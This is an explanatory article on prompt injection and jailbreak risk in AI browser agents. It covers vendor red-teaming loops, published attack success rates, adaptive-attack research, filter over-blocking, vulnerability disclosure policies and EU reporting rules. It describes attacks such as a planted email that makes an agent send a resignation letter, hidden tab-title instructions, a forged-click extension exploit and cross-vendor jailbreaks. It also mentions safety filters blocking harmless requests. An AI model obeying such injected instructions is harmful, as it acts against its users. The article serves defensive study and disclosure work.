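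1. OpenAI trains a language model to write injections. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success.
2. Before the attacking model settles on an injection, it sends a draft to a simulator. The simulator runs the browser agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model revises the draft and tries again, often several times.
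3. When this search turns up a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains the browser agent to ignore such instructions and keep to the user's task. This is called adversarial training, and it concentrates on the attacks that the current agent fails to resist.
4. Staff use the records of successful attacks to improve the parts around the model, such as monitoring and the safety instructions in its context.
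5. OpenAI releases the retrained agent and the changed safeguards to all Atlas users, and the search resumes against the new version.

OpenAI can also feed in techniques that it sees real attackers using.

Reinforcement learning suits the search for attacks because a serious attack may succeed only after dozens of steps. Earlier automated testing mostly found simple failures, such as getting an agent to print a particular phrase. OpenAI's attacking model found longer attacks. In one, it put a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter in the user's name.

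The company can use far more computing power on the search than most attackers can, and it sees the agent's reasoning, which it hides from users. It reports that the attacking model found strategies that had not come up in its human testing or in outside reports. But it published no success rates from before or after the December update, so outsiders cannot tell how much the update helped.

OpenAI does not expect the cycle of attacks and retraining to end. It wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that firm guarantees are hard to give. It aims to make attacks more difficult and costly. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reports that outside experts regard the risk as "a feature not a bug". According to the security company Penligent's summary, OpenAI's March 2026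 guidance puts more weight on limiting what a successful manipulation can do than on recognising every malicious input. This is close to David C's advice on confused deputies.

### Anthropic's published success rates

Anthropic uses a similar mixture of methods. During training, it exposes its models to injections in simulated web pages and rewards them for refusing the injected instructions. It also runs classifiers over all untrusted content that enters the model's context. When a classifier flags something, the software changes how Claude behaves. Human testers also look for new attacks.

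The table gives results that Anthropic published between August 2025 and July 2026, though the tests changed along the way:

| Model or product | Published | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome pilot | August 2025 | 123 prepared attacks, agent acting without approval | 23.6%, or 11.2% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment | 8.0% of attacks, or 1.4% with safeguards |
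| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 148 browser scenarios, no safeguards | 1 scenario (0.68%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | Combinations of techniques known to work | Below 0.08% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |

In the August 2025 pilot, Anthropic also tested four types of attack that exist only in browsers, such as instructions in a tab's title or in form fields that people can't see. New safeguards cut the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to zero. The overall success rate was still 11.2%, which Willison (2025) called "a catastrophic failure rate". He doubted that letting such an agent act alone could be a good idea without complete protection. Anthropic itself did not recommend using the agent that way.

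The November test was harder because the attacker was a program that tried and combined many techniques. Anthropic ran four models under three sets of conditions, so the effect of a better model can be separated from that of better safeguards. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and 8.0% against the newer Opus 4.5. The pilot's safeguards lowered Sonnet 4's rate only to 10.7%, but the improved safeguards lowered it to 2.0%. In this test, better software around the model reduced successful attacks more than a new generation of model did.

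Later models closed much of that gap themselves. The single success in 148 scenarios comes from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview (the test report published with the model), according to hugobowne in *Prompt Injection Robustness*. Anthropic gives the figure for Opus 4.8 in its safety advice to users of Claude in Chrome. It also reported that Opus 5's largest gains in Anthropic's agent tests were in resistance to injection, and The Decoder reported the zero for browser agents.

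These rows don't form a single trend because the November figure is a share of individual attacks, whereas the Mythos Preview figure is a share of scenarios. Anthropic also built most of the tests itself. A result of zero is uncertain too, because if attacks could succeed in 2.3% of scenarios like these, a test of 129 would still find none about one time in twenty (0.977^129 ≈ 0.05). Still, a separate benchmark from the security company Gray Swan also shows improvement. After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5.

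Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. In the same tests of agents, without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. A model can therefore become better at ignoring injected instructions while becoming more willing to help a malicious user.

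How well a model resists attack also depends on where it is working. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. The weakness has shrunk, but graphical computer use still accounted for most of the remaining vulnerability of Claude Haiku 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). Most of those tests left out the safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products. A buyer should ask which model, kind of task and safeguards a success rate refers to.

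### One per cent, a hundred times

Attackers can try again, so a low success rate per attempt may still mean a high chance of eventual success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%. At 0.08% per attempt, the chance over 100 attempts is about 8%, and an attacker needs nearly 900 attempts for a 50% chance. Anthropic wrote of its November results that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

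Published figures show that real attempts are not independent. Against Mythos Preview, attackers on a general injection benchmark succeeded 0.6% of the time with one attempt and 4.8% of the time with 100. Independent attempts would have given about 45%. Against Opus 4.6 on a graphical screen, success rose from 17.8% with one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th without safeguards, and to 57.1% with them. Independent attempts at 17.8% would have reached almost 100% long before the 200th.

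The main reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works half the time on 2% of tasks and never on the rest. The average success rate is still 1% per attempt, but an attacker who picks one task at random and tries 100 times has only about a 2% chance of succeeding, because every attempt fails on the other 98% of tasks. Any such variation between tasks makes the 63% an overestimate.

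Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure, as OpenAI's attacking model does, has a better chance on the next attempt. Success against one victim also makes success against others more likely, because every user has the same model. An attacker who finds a task on which the agent is vulnerable can put the same text in front of everyone who uses the agent for that task. Vendors, however, can see failed attempts across all their users and block the technique before it works.

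For these reasons, a single percentage doesn't describe the risk well. A more useful report would give the share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeds within one attempt and within many, with safeguards on and off. Anthropic's cards now include much of this for some kinds of task.

### When the attacker knows the defence

The choice of test attacks can affect a test's result more than the defence does. A defence often looks strong against a fixed list of old attacks because its developers designed it with those attacks in mind. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works.

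In October 2025, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al.), which tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Earlier in 2025, Qiusi Zhan and colleagues had tested eight defences for agents that read untrusted content, and adaptive attacks succeeded against each one more than half the time.

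These results don't show that Anthropic's low rates are wrong. Most of the 12 defences were research prototypes, and Anthropic and OpenAI both test against attackers that adapt. But those attackers are the vendors' own. If a company trains an agent against its own attacking program and then tests it with the same program or a similar one, the score will improve faster than the agent's resistance to outsiders who use different methods. Anthropic has written that human researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do, and it takes part in outside contests partly for that reason. OpenAI found that its automated attacker discovered attacks people had missed. The simplest explanation is that people and programs find different attacks, in which case a vendor needs both.

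Independent testing of a related safeguard gave a much worse result than the vendor had led people to expect. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which software approves or blocks each action for the user. Willison reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack that, by Rehberger's account, beat auto mode about 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command. The 80% figure doesn't transfer to Claude in Chrome, because Claude Code is not a browser agent, but it shows that one outsider's attack can succeed far more often than the average across prepared tests.

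### Rapid response to jailbreaks

*Rapid Response*, published in November 2024 by Alwin Peng and colleagues working with Anthropic, had already tested the idea of reacting quickly to new jailbreaks instead of waiting for a complete defence. The researchers assumed that a developer would see a few examples of each new technique soon after people began using it. They had a language model write many variations on each example, then used these to train a filter that checks users' messages before the main model answers.

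The best version of the filter was given only one example of each technique. It cut the success rate of further jailbreaks of the same kinds more than 240-fold, and that of variants it had not been trained on more than 15-fold. If a technique had worked 48% of the time, a 240-fold cut would leave 0.2% and a 15-fold cut 3.2%.

The experiment did not test whether a developer would notice a real attack, which is the hardest part of responding to one. A developer learns of a new jailbreak only when monitoring detects it or a helpful user reports it, and somebody who keeps a technique private can go on using it. The researchers also tested the filter against known techniques, not against people trying to get around it.

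Later work tried to anticipate attacks. In January 2025, Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, although a few participants in a public challenge the next month got past them. In its loop for Atlas, OpenAI likewise generates its own examples of prompt injection instead of waiting for attackers to supply them, and it changes the agent as well as the filters.

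In late 2026, filters still block some legitimate work. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, it temporarily set its jailbreak filters to a wider safety margin, which blocks more harmless requests, while it worked on reducing false alarms. It had found no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category. In November, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Claude Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and described the safeguards as equally robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). When Fable blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead, so the user still gets an answer after a false alarm, though a somewhat worse one. A browser agent has no such easy fallback, because if a filter wrongly flags a page in the middle of a booking, the agent must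 either carry on or stop.

### Confirmations, logged-out modes and a forged click

Testing and retraining can show how often a particular set of attacks succeeds against the current agent, but they can't limit what an untested attack might do. That limit has to come from restricting what the agent can do after an attack succeeds.

In Atlas's logged-out mode, the agent browses without the user's credentials, so an injected instruction can't open the mailbox or spend money from a saved account, even if the agent follows it. The agent can still reveal whatever the user typed into the conversation, or give a false answer. OpenAI recommends this mode whenever a task doesn't need an account, and otherwise recommends logging in only to the sites involved. The mode is hardly a limitation for comparing hotel prices, but it rules out answering email, which is the task in both companies' examples of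 a serious attack.

When an agent works inside a user's account, the main protection is a confirmation step. Atlas asks the user before certain consequential actions, such as buying something or sending an email, and a "Watch Mode" keeps the user involved on sensitive sites. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* describes similar rules at Anthropic in 2025. Users could restrict Claude to particular websites and had to approve purchases and publications. Anthropic also blocked some categories of websites altogether, including financial services.

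If 1% of injections get past the model and the user spots nine in ten of the resulting bad requests, one attack in a thousand succeeds. This optimistically assumes that the model and the user make unrelated mistakes. A user would notice a resignation letter, but might approve a plausible reply to a supplier with the wrong file attached. Confirmations also protect only the actions that trigger them. The Copilot attacks moved data out through image requests and saved files, for which nobody had thought to require confirmation.

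Anthropic has since moved towards automatic approval. In the Cowork side panel of Claude in Chrome, the default setting lets Claude take actions it judges lower-risk and stops anything that looks unsafe. Users see fewer requests and may read the remaining ones more carefully. However, software now decides what looks unsafe, and it can also make mistakes, as auto mode did in Rehberger's test.

Asking for confirmation also protects users only if the code checks that the confirmation came from them. In July 2026 the security company Manifold Security disclosed a flaw in Claude for Chrome. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the extension waits for the user's click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks, but it did not check that a person had clicked. Another extension in the same browser could forge the click and, without having to persuade the model, make Claude read the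 user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high by default, and critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking", because Claude then read the data silently.

Exploiting this flaw is harder than sending an email, because an attacker must first get a malicious extension onto the victim's computer. But the flaw would not have affected any of the success rates in the table, and further adversarial training would not have fixed it, since Claude was carrying out a task that its own software had requested. The vulnerability is incidental. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, so a developer can remove the flaw with an ordinary check in the extension's code.

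## What 264 AI vendors say about reporting flaws

Outside researchers found EchoLeak, the forged click in Claude for Chrome and many of OpenClaw's bugs, and they needed somewhere to send their reports. Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh checked 264 AI vendors' published policies to see which kinds of reports they accept. Of these vendors, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting any kind of vulnerability, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

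The researchers drew their sample from nine categories of AI product listed by Gartner, a market research firm whose product lists guide many corporate buyers. They merged the entries by company and excluded firms that only sell AI consulting or add a chatbot to their website. They then looked for each vendor's policy on its own site, on platforms that host bug bounties (programmes that pay for valid reports), and in security.txt files, where a website can publish its security contact. About 40% of the vendors ran a bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 21 vendors gave only an email address or similar contact.

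The researchers divided the 168 documents they found into standard parts, such as scope and rewards, and picked out 422 passages about AI. Two of them independently classified the same 100 passages and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One researcher then classified the rest.

The study used archived web pages to date 205 AI-related policy changes between 2018 and 2025. The earliest was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. Seven companies changed their policies in 2023 and at least twenty in 2024. According to the study, the software company Asana was the first to accept reports of prompt injection, in 2020. That is probably a mistake, because Willison coined the term only in September 2022.

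### What the percentages count

The study reports acceptance rates of 71% for prompt injections, 27% for jailbreaks and 17% for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Each rate is a share of the times the policies listed that type of flaw, whether to include or exclude it, not a share of the 264 vendors or of the 48 that mention AI.

| Type of flaw | Listed as in scope | Listed as out of scope | Share accepted |
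|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

If each mention comes from a different vendor, 10 of the 264 vendors (about 4%) expressly invite reports of prompt injection, and three invite reports of jailbreaks. The 17% figure for hallucination comes from the study's opening summary, but its results give 14%, which is correct for one acceptance in seven mentions. With so few mentions, one vendor's policy change can move a percentage by several points.

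When a policy defined a flaw by the security property it breaks, such as access to another customer's data, the vendor accepted it in 29 of 32 cases (91%). Vendors were much less consistent about flaws defined by technique or by the content of the output. This pattern is more reliable than the individual figures. A researcher with a working prompt injection therefore has a better chance of acceptance if the report leads with the stolen data, but a researcher with a jailbreak often has no stolen data to show.

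### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues group the vendors into three profiles. The 46 proactive vendors (17%) state how they handle reports about AI. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encourage such reports and explain what qualifies. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, have added AI products or types of flaw to their existing lists with little explanation. The other eight, which at the time included OpenAI and GitHub, excluded AI issues from their reward programmes and offered a separate, unpaid route such as a form or email address.

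The 115 silent vendors (44%) accept vulnerability reports but have not updated their policies for AI. Some may still fix AI flaws. Cursor's policy did not mention AI vulnerabilities, but the company patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its coding agent. Another 49 silent vendors use platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which have added AI categories to their submission forms. A researcher can select "prompt injection" without knowing whether the vendor will treat it as a vulnerability.

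Of the 103 vendors classed as restrictive (39%), 96 have no reporting channel at all and only seven expressly refuse AI reports, so the 39% overstates how many have decided against them. One of the seven, the Brazilian bank Nubank, described its exclusion as temporary. The counts also don't quite add up, because the study reports that 48 vendors mention AI, but the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse make 53.

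Only 8% of the companies that provide models had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of those that sell data science and machine-learning platforms. The 68% figure is worrying because platforms of this kind, such as Langflow, often hold credentials for other systems.

### Bounties and legal protection

Only 33 bounty programmes published what they pay for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same rates as for other vulnerabilities. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No programme offered a higher top reward for AI flaws than for conventional ones.

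Researchers need legal protection as well as money. Testing a model usually means sending it many automated requests, which a vendor's terms of service may forbid. Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for other companies, warns that broad readings of these terms can discourage people from looking for flaws. The usual remedy is a "safe harbour", a vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found such a clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't.

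A joint guide from the US agency CISA and other agencies similarly tells software suppliers to let researchers report vulnerabilities without fear of undue legal action or retaliation. According to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, the guide is also meant for online service providers, so it applies to companies that run models on their own servers. HackerOne and academic researchers have called for protection for people who test AI systems and for a coordinated way to disclose what they find. A safe harbour covers only the vendor that grants it, so someone trying one jailbreak on eight companies' models needs permission from all eight.

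### Why vendors refuse reports, and what researchers answer

Five vendors in the Edinburgh study excluded faults that could not be reliably reproduced, which Meta worded as "cannot consistently be reproduced". A triage team has good reason to want a repeatable demonstration. However, a model may answer the same prompt differently from one day to the next, as Microsoft notes in its advice on responding to AI incidents. A strict rule would therefore exclude an attack that works once in 20 attempts.

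Researchers answer that a report can include a success rate. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public trial of this at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024. The organisers gave participants a document stating what the model was for. Participants then had to show, with enough test results, that the model failed at that purpose, and an independent panel settled disputes.

Vendors also refuse some reports because the flaw has no patch. OpenAI told researchers that problems with model security don't suit a bounty because they are not separate vulnerabilities "that can be fixed directly". Google excluded jailbreaks from its rewards partly because stopping them completely may be infeasible, and partly because they affect only the user's own session. Piao and colleagues argue that vendors who say this effectively admit to shipping products they can't fully repair. Reports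 of such flaws can still be useful. Anthropic has extended its bounty to universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request, to improve its safeguards.

Vendors also exclude risks that come with a feature. Seven said that some reported "attacks" were expected behaviour, and Google wrote that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features". For example, a model that can write persuasive letters can also be used for fraud. Paying for every example would use up a bounty budget without telling the vendor anything new, so a separate channel for such reports is reasonable, provided that somebody reads them. Piao and colleagues ask vendors to track the reports, monitor misuse and share enough data for outsiders to study the harm. They don't ask vendors to treat all of these cases as vulnerabilities.

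*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) goes further, proposing to extend coordinated disclosure beyond security to algorithmic flaws in general. It argues that people who find harm from AI have no structured process for reporting it. Under the proposal, a vendor could no longer close a report just because no attacker was involved.

### Policies, papers and incidents

Piao and colleagues also checked whether the policies cover the kinds of failure the public hears about. They took 1,130 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and matched 320 to vendors in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of the matched incidents and misinformation for 15%. Only about 5% of vendors accept reports about such content.

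The study compared the vendors' policies with academic papers from four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024. Its summary gives the number of papers as 260, but its methods section mentions 359. Like the policies, the papers mostly concern technical attacks. Vendors were often years behind researchers. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, and Google and Microsoft were the first vendors to accept reports of it, in 2023.

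The mismatch with public incidents comes partly from the sources. The database relies on press reports and public submissions, so it is more likely to include a chatbot's embarrassing answer than a data leak that a vendor quietly fixed. Security conferences mainly publish work on security.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers read vendors' policies but did not observe how vendors handled reports. Cursor fixed a type of flaw that its policy never mentioned, and a vendor that promises a reply within days may never send one. The researchers also could not see private programmes. The study cites one direct test, in which Boucher and colleagues told several companies that invisible characters could mislead their language software. The companies responded little, and most had not fixed the problem at the time. Researchers could run a fuller test by sending the same harmless report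 to every vendor and recording who answers, how soon and with what decision.

### One jailbreak, eight companies' services

A 2025 case gives some idea of how vendors respond to a flaw that affects many of them. David Kuszmar found a jailbreak that worked, with almost the same wording, on AI services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Google, X, Meta and Mistral. He reported it to Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which passes vulnerability reports to the affected companies and agrees a publication date when several are involved. Jacob Liddle reported a second jailbreak, which worked on seven of the eight.

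CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) records that the centre notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published the note on 25 April, 50 days after the first notices and 17 days after X's. The note has no vendor entry for Microsoft.

The note includes a statement from only one company, DeepSeek, which replied on 27 March that this was a traditional jailbreak and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. The note lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, but its description includes DeepSeek among the affected services. The other six notified companies have the status "Unknown". According to the note, various unnamed vendors have made statements and changed their services.

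A company that used one of these services could not tell from the note whether its provider had done anything, partly because of the note's format. In another note, Cullen, who also wrote the one on the two jailbreaks, explains that CERT/CC's machine-readable notes mainly identify vendors, not products, and support only two statuses, affected and not affected. Neither status describes a vendor that has made the jailbreak work less often.

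CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own but thought their spread across so many services raised the risk. A report to one vendor would not have shown that spread.

### FLARE-AI: one report for many recipients

Without a coordinator, Kuszmar would have had to find and fill in a form for each company. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight had arrangements for sharing reports with other organisations.

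| Reporting system | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bounty on Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 |
| Google's AI bounty | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| Anthropic's form on HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS (attacks on AI) | 15 | 53 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 |

Reporting one flaw to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would require filling in at least 17 fields (4 + 8 + 5) on three forms with different questions. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting website, to let people send one report to many organisations.

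The person reporting a flaw first states on the form whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The first two answers determine which later questions appear. For Kuszmar's jailbreak, "no" to harm and "yes" to malicious use would lead to the vulnerability questions.

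The site then produces a report in a standard format that other software can read. It suggests recipients based on the systems the reporter named, and the reporter chooses which of them receive the report. FLARE-AI does not store the report, and a reporter who prefers to handle disclosure alone can download it.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while the companies that receive reports wanted more detail, such as the exact model version and whether the person used a website, a programming interface or another company's product. The designers settled on six required fields and many optional ones. They also renamed the "Policy violations" field "Potential policy violations", because the original seemed to accuse the reporter of wrongdoing. Academic researchers pointed out that slight flattery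 or misinformation may barely harm one person but do serious damage across millions of users, so reporters now give the severity for individuals and for society separately.

There is little evidence of the form's use so far. In test sessions, security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier, and the designers fixed the problems the researchers had with the form. These tests show that experts can complete it, but not that more people will report flaws or that vendors will respond faster. Longpre and colleagues leave those questions to future research. Several of the organisations they consulted are also meant to receive the reports, so their support is not an independent evaluation.

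FLARE-AI also connects to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosures, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. CERT/CC experts review the reports that arrive this way. If a report warrants action, they can contact the affected companies, assign a CVE number and publish a note. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project, says people who spot a problem in one model usually don't check whether other vendors' products share it.

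FLARE-AI doesn't remove the obstacles inside each vendor. A company that excludes jailbreaks can close a FLARE-AI report about one as quickly as any other report. Easier submission may add to the triage backlog, and security researchers warned the designers that near-identical reports could flood the system. Sending details of an unfixed flaw to more recipients also makes a leak more likely. FLARE-AI doesn't format reports for regulators, so a company with a legal duty to report incidents needs another way to do so.

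### A hosted model has no version number to look up

A CVE entry works well for software like Langflow because it can name the version that contains the fix. A hosted model often has no version number that users can see. The provider may replace the model, edit its system prompt or retrain a filter without changing the product's name. A researcher whose attack stops working can't tell whether the provider fixed the flaw or the model happened to answer differently.

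FLARE-AI's own sample report illustrates the problem. It describes an attack that copied part of a model through OpenAI's programming interface, and it gives the version as "GPT-3.5-Turbo", a name OpenAI used for several successive models. An entry for a flaw like this would need the dates on which the attack worked, the access route and settings, and how many attempts succeeded. FLARE-AI has optional fields for much of this, including a session identifier that lets the provider find the conversation in its logs.

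Bieringer and colleagues ask vendors to give each model an exact identifier and show it to ordinary users, who may be the ones reporting flaws. They also address secrecy, since vendors rarely share a model so that others can check a report. If a certain string makes a private model repeat its training data, for example, the researcher could reproduce the effect on a public model, and other vendors could then test their own. This works only if the researcher has identified the true cause, which Bieringer and colleagues concede may be impossible.

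CERT/CC has met similar problems in its coordination work. Its *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* began as a list of difficulties with internet-connected devices, from a study in 2014–15, and CERT/CC later found that many of them also apply to AI. Analysts can see a model's inputs and outputs but little of what happens in between. Products may depend on one version of a supplier's model, which makes them hard to update. Many developers also underestimate how hostile the environment around their systems will be.

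CERT/CC's experience with vendors fits the Edinburgh figures. New vendors are often unprepared for outside reports, and CERT/CC compares their reactions to the stages of grief, starting with denial. Many conversations with vendors repeat decades-old arguments about disclosure. AI also adds a new disagreement, because it's not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean.

### Adapting CVE, CWE and severity scores

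Ari Marzouk spent six months examining AI coding tools and found more than 30 vulnerabilities in over ten products, according to BeyondMachines, a security news site. All the tools he tested were open to the same kind of attack, which used ordinary features of the code editor to target its user. His work led to 24 CVE numbers, each identifying a specific flaw for a vendor to fix. Kuszmar's jailbreak affected eight services, but CERT/CC covered it in a single note with no CVE number.

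People in the field disagree about how much of the existing reporting process to rebuild. Palo Alto Networks, in *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, wants new standards for AI vulnerabilities to become part of trusted systems such as the CVE Program. Bieringer and colleagues argue that adapting existing processes is "doomed to fail", and want an independent body to oversee reports of AI security incidents. Marzouk's results support using existing systems for flaws in the software around a model. Bieringer and colleagues have a stronger case for weaknesses that many models share, because a catalogue entry for these cannot name a repaired version.

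*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, an early proposal for using CVE numbers, made the more modest suggestion that numbering flaws in machine-learning algorithms might connect the academic researchers who knew about them with the security teams that run the affected systems. FLARE-AI has the same aim. It can convert a report into the formats that CERT/CC, CISA and AI incident databases use, and it fills in the fields that a CVE entry needs.

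FLARE-AI draws on CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), MITRE's catalogue of types of weakness, to describe the cause of a flaw. One of FLARE-AI's examples is CWE-20, improper input validation, which suits a program that fails to check a number before using it. Applying that category to a prompt injection could lead readers to think that better checking would solve the problem, and David C rejects this comparison with SQL injection. Reporters may also have to guess the cause, because an outsider rarely knows whether a closed model failed because of its training data, the developer's instructions or something else.

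Severity scoring has a similar gap. A jailbreak that produces instructions for making a weapon may cause no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the CVSS formula would then give it 0.0. If an analyst instead counted the broken safety rule as a small loss of integrity, and the attack were as easy as the one on the search-box bug, the score would be 6.42 × 0.22 + 3.9 ≈ 5.3, or "medium". Neither number reflects how dangerous the instructions are. The formula also doesn't include a success rate, only a choice between low and high attack complexity.

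Some vendors have therefore written their own scales. Piao and colleagues found four vendors with severity ratings specific to AI, including Microsoft. Google assesses a flaw's impact and probability separately. These scales help a vendor rank its own reports, but customers can't use them to compare one vendor's "high" with another's.

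## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: legal deadlines for flaws that may have no patch

The vendors in the Edinburgh study could choose which reports to accept and whether to disclose attacks on their products. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) takes away part of that choice. Since 11 September 2026, a company that sells software or connected devices in the EU has had to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product. Most of the Act's other duties, including its security requirements for new products, apply from 11 December 2027. The rules work well for a vulnerability that a patch removes, but they are harder to apply to prompt injection.

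### Which AI products the Act covers

The Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning software or hardware that can connect to a device or network. It applies when a company supplies such a product on the EU market in the course of business, even free of charge. A program that a company writes only for its own staff is outside the Act. Open-source code usually is too, unless someone supplies it commercially. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Guidance Now Out* (2026) gives examples of what would count as commercial supply, such as charging a price or requiring users' personal data for purposes unrelated to improving the software.

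Much of an AI product runs on remote servers. The Act treats these as part of the product if the product would lose one of its functions without them and the maker designed their software or had it designed under its responsibility. The Act calls this remote data processing. Mondaq's *Does The EU Cyber Resilience Act Apply To Your Product?* gives the example of a cloud service that lets people control a smart thermostat from an app. However, the European Commission's July 2026 guidance excludes software that runs remotely and users merely access, unless something else brings it within the Act.

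On this test, ChatGPT Atlas and Claude in Chrome are probably covered because people install them, and the servers behind them probably are too. An assistant that people open only as a web page probably isn't covered, even if it uses the same model and an attacker could steal the same email through it. The test is harder to apply when a company builds an installed app on another firm's hosted model, because the company didn't design the model's software. The model may then fall outside the product, but the company would still have to consider it when assessing the product's risks.

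### Reports within 24 and 72 hours

Makers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. An incident is severe if it seriously affects a product's ability to protect data or functions, even if the product's code has no vulnerability. If a company had sold LiteLLM commercially, the poisoned releases would probably have counted as a severe incident rather than an actively exploited vulnerability, since the source code was sound.

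| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | Within a month after the 72-hour notification |

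The duty also applies to products that were on sale before the Act. It doesn't apply to flaws that researchers find in good faith and that nobody has used maliciously, so Microsoft would not have had to report EchoLeak or ReLeak.

Companies file reports through the Single Reporting Platform, run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report goes to ENISA and to a national incident response team, normally in the country where the company makes most of its decisions about product security. That team shares the report with its counterparts wherever the product is available. According to the European Commission's web page *Cyber Resilience Act*, the team may delay this sharing in exceptional cases, on cybersecurity grounds. The company must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users.

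Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) confirms that the platform opened on 11 September, the day the reporting duty began. Staff have to type each report into a web form because other software can't connect to the platform. The platform doesn't yet accept voluntary reports, so it can't replace the reporting channels researchers use.

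The platform's reminder clock can also show the wrong deadline. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 15 October, it sets the second deadline 48 hours after the company files its early warning. A company that files two hours after becoming aware sees a deadline at hour 50, which is 22 hours before the legal deadline at hour 72. One that files late, at hour 30, sees a deadline at hour 78, six hours after the legal one. Companies should therefore keep their own record of when they became aware.

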